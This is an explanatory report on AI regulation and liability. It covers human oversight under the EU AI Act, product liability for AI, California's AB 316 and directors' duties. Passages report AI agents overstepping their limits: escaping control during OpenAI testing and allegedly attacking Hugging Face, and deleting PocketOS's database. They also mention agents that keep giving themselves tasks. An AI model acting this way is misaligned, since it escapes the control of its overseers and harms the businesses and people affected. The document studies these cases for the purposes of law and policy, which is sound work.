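| White House accord | Voluntary, in effect | Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

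The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, since it would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028.

All four measures mainly concern the companies that develop advanced models. If the manufacturer's invoice agent runs on Claude, an auditor might examine how Anthropic tests the model, but nobody would check whether the manufacturer caps daily payments. The measures might not cover the factory's robot at all, because a model that sorts parts is unlikely to count as advanced.

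Regulators have good reasons to begin with developers. They can inspect six companies far more easily than a million deployers, and a flaw in one model can affect all its users. But developers don't know how each customer will use a model, and many of the recorded failures depended partly on how much access the deployer had given its AI. These include the failures at PocketOS and Binance, which an audit of the model's developer would probably not have prevented.

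### Does a mandatory overseer protect anyone?

The AI Act relies on human oversight as one of its central safeguards, but critics argue that lawmakers have required something people can't do. The best-known version of this argument is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which compared the assumptions in 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. It concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require.

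Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight can do harm. A government agency that relies on a human to catch mistakes may adopt a poor algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency or the vendor can blame that person. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

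Green wrote about algorithms that advise officials, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. His argument is probably stronger for agents, because an official may consider a few dozen cases a day while an agent takes thousands of actions. Anthropic's testers could refuse dangerous commands but approved most of them.

The AI Act deals with automation bias mainly by requiring developers to make overseers aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the working environment cause the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases a clerk must review and whether her bonus depends on speed. The survey of developers by Wu and colleagues also suggests that awareness may not help much.

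Defenders can reply that the critics' evidence is mostly about badly designed oversight. The Swedish mammography trial, and how carefully Claude's users review its plans, suggest that people can exercise judgement when they have a manageable number of important decisions to make. Article 14 allows a firm to organise oversight this way.

In another defence, Baum and colleagues say that anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets an agent's rules beforehand and later revises them, arguably satisfies Article 14. It can still fail if the person writes a bad rule, the agent misinterprets or breaks a good one, or nobody notices the problem during inspection. Baum and colleagues also recognise that carefully written rules can create an illusion of control.

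If the law stopped requiring a human overseer, a firm might save the overseer's wages and add no other safeguard. A person can also do things an automatic limit can't, such as listen to a job applicant who says the system has confused her with somebody else. The case for the requirement is weakest when the law accepts the mere presence of an overseer as evidence of safety.

### Requiring proof

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public should then be able to review that justification. Regulators could similarly require firms to test their overseers.

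A basic test can be short. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a clerk catches more than 80% of bad payments. If the clerk caught exactly 80%, her chance of catching 14 planted errors in a row would be 0.8^14, or about 4%, so catching all 14 would meet that standard. If she missed one, she would need to catch 21 out of 22. Showing a rate above 95% would take 59 catches in a row. Someone who caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would usually miss the first one.

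The firm would have to test the clerk at her normal workload, because someone who catches every planted error at 20 payments an hour may miss most of them at 400. This would make up for the AI Act's lack of a rule on how much time a reviewer must have. The firm would also have to hide the planted errors among ordinary payments and repeat the test when the AI agent or the workload changes.

Passing would show only that the clerk can catch the kinds of error the firm thought to plant. Firms might choose easy ones, so a regulator or outside auditor should supply some of the planted errors. The robot is harder to test, since nobody can safely stage a real collision. The factory could test its scanner with a dummy, and use simulated faults to see whether an operator notices that the arm is sorting parts wrongly.

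If an overseer fails the test, the firm could give her fewer decisions, rely more on automatic limits or withdraw the agent. EU regulators may not need a new law to demand such evidence, because Article 14 already requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should draw on current research into automation bias. Most of those standards are unfinished, so the people drafting them could still include such a test before December 2027.

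## Who is liable when an unsupervised AI causes harm?

A firm that uses an AI system usually can't avoid liability by blaming the system. But the victim often has to prove that some person was careless, which is difficult if no person made the decision that caused the harm. EU rules that start on 9 December 2026 will make it easier to sue the companies that make AI products, but they will do much less for people harmed by the way a firm uses those products.

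In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the website gave the real policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada refused him a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot.

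In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

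Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. He didn't make firms liable for every mistake by their software, so a firm with good test records might have defended itself better.

### Three kinds of claim

To prove negligence, the victim generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Reed and colleagues explain that this is difficult with AI because a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, while the customer knows the job but may not know the weaknesses. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reached its decision.

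Liability depends on how precisely a court expects the defendant to have foreseen the harm. A factory owner can't predict every movement of a robot that uses a learned model, but can easily predict that it will sometimes move unexpectedly and might hit someone. Courts often require only that the general kind of accident was foreseeable.

An employer is also liable for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a forklift driver carelessly hits a visitor, the visitor can sue the firm. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because it requires an employee who did something wrong, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of carelessness. A court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. This test works for an agent that pays a bill twice, but less well for errors that no person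 would make.

Since 1985, EU product liability law has let people injured by defective products claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. Victims also struggled to show what was wrong with a complicated machine when its maker had all the technical records.

### A robot injures an electrician

Suppose a robot arm sorts parts in an EU factory. One company made the arm, another developed the model that controls it, and an integrator installed it with a laser scanner that stops the arm when people approach. The arm moves at up to one metre per second and takes half a second to stop, so it needs at least 1.3 metres of space, and the integrator set the scanner to 1.4 metres.

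A software update then lets the arm move at two metres per second. It now needs 1.8 metres, but nobody changes the scanner. The arm hits an electrician from an outside firm and breaks her wrist. No person chose that movement, and the factory's staff may not have known that the arm could move so fast.

If she were the factory's employee, she would normally claim through a workplace-injury scheme, which often pays without proof of fault but may restrict lawsuits against the employer. Because she is an outside contractor, she may be able to sue all four companies.

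| Defendant | What she must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Factory owner | It was careless, for example by accepting the update without a new risk assessment, and this caused her injury | It relied on the integrator's advice |
| Integrator | It was careless about the scanner, or it counts as the manufacturer of a defective installation | It had no part in the update |
| Robot maker | The arm was defective and caused her injury | The update came from another company without its consent |
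| Model developer | The update was defective and made the arm unsafe | The update was sound, but the installation was badly designed |

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes the last two claims easier. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, including when they supply it online. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The electrician doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

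A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. Under the directive, it can't use this defence if the defect came from software within its control, including updates it supplied or approved. If the robot maker approved the model developer's update, both can be liable. A manufacturer doesn't approve another company's software merely by making it technically possible to install.

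The integrator could also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the arm after the sale. The factory owner could too, if its own staff retrained the model and the arm became more dangerous in a way that wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment.

If several companies are liable under the directive, the electrician can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then dispute their shares among themselves. This means no liable company can avoid paying her by blaming the others. It also protects her if one of them has gone bankrupt.

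### Proving that software was defective

The electrician doesn't have the test results or the robot's logs. Under the directive, once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A maker whose robot lacks legally required logging would therefore be at a disadvantage.

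Even with the records, she might be unable to explain why the model chose a particular movement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The law then presumes whichever she has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer can still try to disprove it.

In her case, the speed and stopping distance may be enough to show that the installation was unsafe. That would be harder to show if the arm had kept to its old speed and made one strange movement that nobody could reproduce.

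Manufacturers also keep the defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. A model developer might argue that no available test could have revealed a rare error. But the directive's introduction states that a manufacturer which designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm the product causes. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile the defence with that statement. Member states may also remove the defence for certain types of product.

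According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new EU product liability rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older robots stay under the 1985 rules, but from that date an update that substantially modifies a robot can legally make it a new product. Doubling the speed of a robot's arm might count as such a modification.

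### What the EU rules leave out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used entirely for business and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses don't qualify.

If the manufacturer's invoice agent sends $5 million to a fraudster, the manufacturer therefore can't use the directive to recover the money from the agent's developer. Car rental firms like those that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database couldn't use the directive either. These businesses have to rely mainly on contracts and national law, and software contracts often limit how much the supplier must pay.

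The directive also does little about firms that only use a product. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring negligence claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

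The electrician's claim against the factory owner therefore depends on the negligence law of the country where she was hurt. If the owner followed the integrator's instructions and had no reason to doubt them, she may lose. Countries could avoid this by making the owner liable without fault, as many already do for the keepers of cars. The owner profits from the robot and can insure it. Opponents say this would make a careful owner pay for defects it couldn't detect, and might discourage firms from buying robots that are safer than the machines they replace.

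### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has taken a narrower approach. Its law AB 316, which the law firm Baker Botts describes as "narrow but targeted", took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office presents the law as a simple guardrail that will still work as the technology changes (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

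The law removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove a claim, such as negligence, which according to the California Legislature means a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

A firm can't argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This second argument depends on what the firm knew and which precautions it took. A firm that had never tested its agent would have trouble showing that testing wouldn't have revealed the danger.

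### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

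Those warnings are fairly good evidence that OpenAI knew of the general danger. Using them in court could discourage companies from publishing warnings, but the complaint doesn't rely on them alone. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke its unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

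California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation by each of the two named defendants for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could count many more violations, for example by including separate misleading statements. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more.

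An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That may be true, but a problem can be foreseeable even if the whole industry shares it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

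### Directors' duty to monitor

Company directors can also face lawsuits for failing to supervise the business. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders can bring a "Caremark" claim, named after a 1996 case. The directors are liable if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or if they had one and deliberately ignored its warnings. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the injured electrician.

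These claims rarely succeed because shareholders must show bad faith, not just bad judgement. Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) describes a case that a court allowed to proceed. Three people died in 2015 after a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream. Food safety was critical for a company that sold only ice cream, but Blue Bell's board had no committee for it, no process for management to report on it and no record of having discussed it.

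By contrast, in August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over a panel that blew out of an aircraft in flight. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* reports that the court found the board had strong reporting systems and had used its judgement about how to respond to risks. Directors don't have the same discretion about whether to obey clear legal requirements.

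In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI leaves this legal standard unchanged but affects how people prove good or bad faith. Directors can't have deliberately ignored a warning that an AI monitoring system never gave them, but they may be liable if they learn that the system is missing problems and do nothing. Signs that it is missing problems could include whistleblower complaints that don't match its reports, or a sudden fall in the number of alerts.

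The duty can therefore cover AI agents, especially those that do work the whole business depends on. Directors are unlikely to be liable if an invoice agent makes one bad payment. A bank's directors would be in a much worse position if they were told that its automated reviewer had missed half the planted frauds, but kept using it for a year without discussing the result.

Courts have barely addressed this question. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis noted in May 2026 that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk (*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). A newer suit in California, described in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, concerns how Google trains its models, not what its agents do.

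### Is there always someone to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is to blame for the harm a machine causes. In his view, it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually can. But a machine that learns as it works may develop behaviour that neither of them chose or could have predicted, so blaming either would be unjust. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

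Most current AI agents don't quite fit his description, because the underlying model changes only when a developer updates it. But they can still behave unpredictably in new situations, so the problem he describes remains.

One reply is that people control the decision to use an unpredictable machine. If a factory owner knows that a robot arm may move unexpectedly and lets it work beside people without a scanner, the owner is to blame for taking that risk. This answers many cases, but if everyone took every reasonable precaution and a very rare error still injured someone, it is hard to say who did wrong. The same is true of some ordinary accidents, such as when a well-maintained brake fails.

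Other philosophers doubt that this leaves a responsibility gap special to AI. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that responsibility takes several forms and that people can still apply them to harm involving AI. Baum and colleagues rely on one of these forms, answerability. They argue that someone who sets an agent's limits must explain herself to those it harms, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

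This position is reasonable because explaining what happened and paying compensation don't require anyone to be guilty. Product liability has separated payment from blame for decades. Matthias's argument is much stronger against punishment, because it would be unfair to imprison an engineer for an error she couldn't have predicted or prevented.

### Blaming the nearest worker

In practice, people may blame a nearby worker who had little control over the automated system, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

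In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on one person to stay alert through long, uneventful trips.

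In the electrician's case, the factory technician who clicked "install" on the update may have had no way to know that it doubled the arm's speed, even though he would be the obvious person to blame.

Firms often respond to unclear responsibility by naming an owner for each agent. The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted this partly because they feared that agents without an owner to shut them down would keep giving themselves tasks. But they also found that firms have difficulty overseeing every agent and its decisions.

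Naming an owner has advantages. Alerts go to a particular person, and a supplier with a complaint knows whom to ask. It may also help victims in court. If the owner carelessly ignores a warning, the firm is liable for her negligence as it would be for any other employee's. Victims can then point to a human mistake, which is often missing when an AI causes harm.

But an owner without enough time or power can easily be blamed for harm they couldn't have prevented. If a manager owns 300 agents and spends all of her 160 working hours a month on them, she has 32 minutes a month for each. She may also be unable to change a model that another company developed, or to stop an agent that her own bosses want to keep running. Naming her as the owner in a register doesn't by itself provide "meaningful human control". The philosophical theory of such control that Baum and colleagues draw on requires at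 least one person who understands what the system can do and is in a suitable position to take responsibility for it.

Before appointing an owner, a firm should therefore check that she has the information, understanding, time and power to supervise the agent. It could limit how many agents one person may own and let her refuse any she can't control. If an executive denies her request for another reviewer, the firm should record the refusal so that the executive is accountable for it later.

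### Insurance

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A firm's existing policy may not cover harm caused by an AI agent.

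One reason for insurers to be cautious is that many firms' agents could fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from an agent. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is less than one in 500. If all the firms use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which few insurers could survive.

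Other insurers see a new market. In 2025, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London, the Canadian startup Armilla began offering cover for losses when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. The American startup AIUC combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits.

Insurers could also make firms adopt controls that the law doesn't require. After a wave of ransomware attacks, many cyber insurers refused to cover firms that protected important accounts with only a password. For AI agents, they could require a daily cap on payments or a tested way to stop the agent. But pricing this insurance fairly requires data on how often agents fail, which hardly anyone has. An insurer might also accept a certificate without checking whether the controls work.

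### Should an AI be a legal person?

A legal person can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so an AI wouldn't have to be conscious or human to become one. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea, and the Parliament dropped it from its 2020 recommendations on AI liability.

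Supporters argue that personhood could simplify claims. The electrician could sue the robot itself, and a compulsory insurance fund in its name would pay her. She wouldn't need to work out which of four companies had caused the accident.

The main objection to making an AI a legal person is that it has no money unless somebody gives it some. If a firm gives an agent $10,000 and the agent causes a $5 million loss, the victims could be left with $10,000 while the firm keeps its past profits. The firm would also have less reason to be careful, because it would have less to fear from a claim for damages. Compulsory insurance and joint liability can give victims most of the same benefits without making the AI a person. In 2024, Utah passed a law that forbids its public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person.

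Some people support personhood because they think AI systems may have interests of their own. Even if they are right, that wouldn't settle who should pay for the harm an AI does.

Even if the law bans AI personhood, firms can still shield themselves from liability to some extent. A firm can already put an AI agent in a subsidiary that has very little money, and courts make the parent company pay only in limited circumstances.
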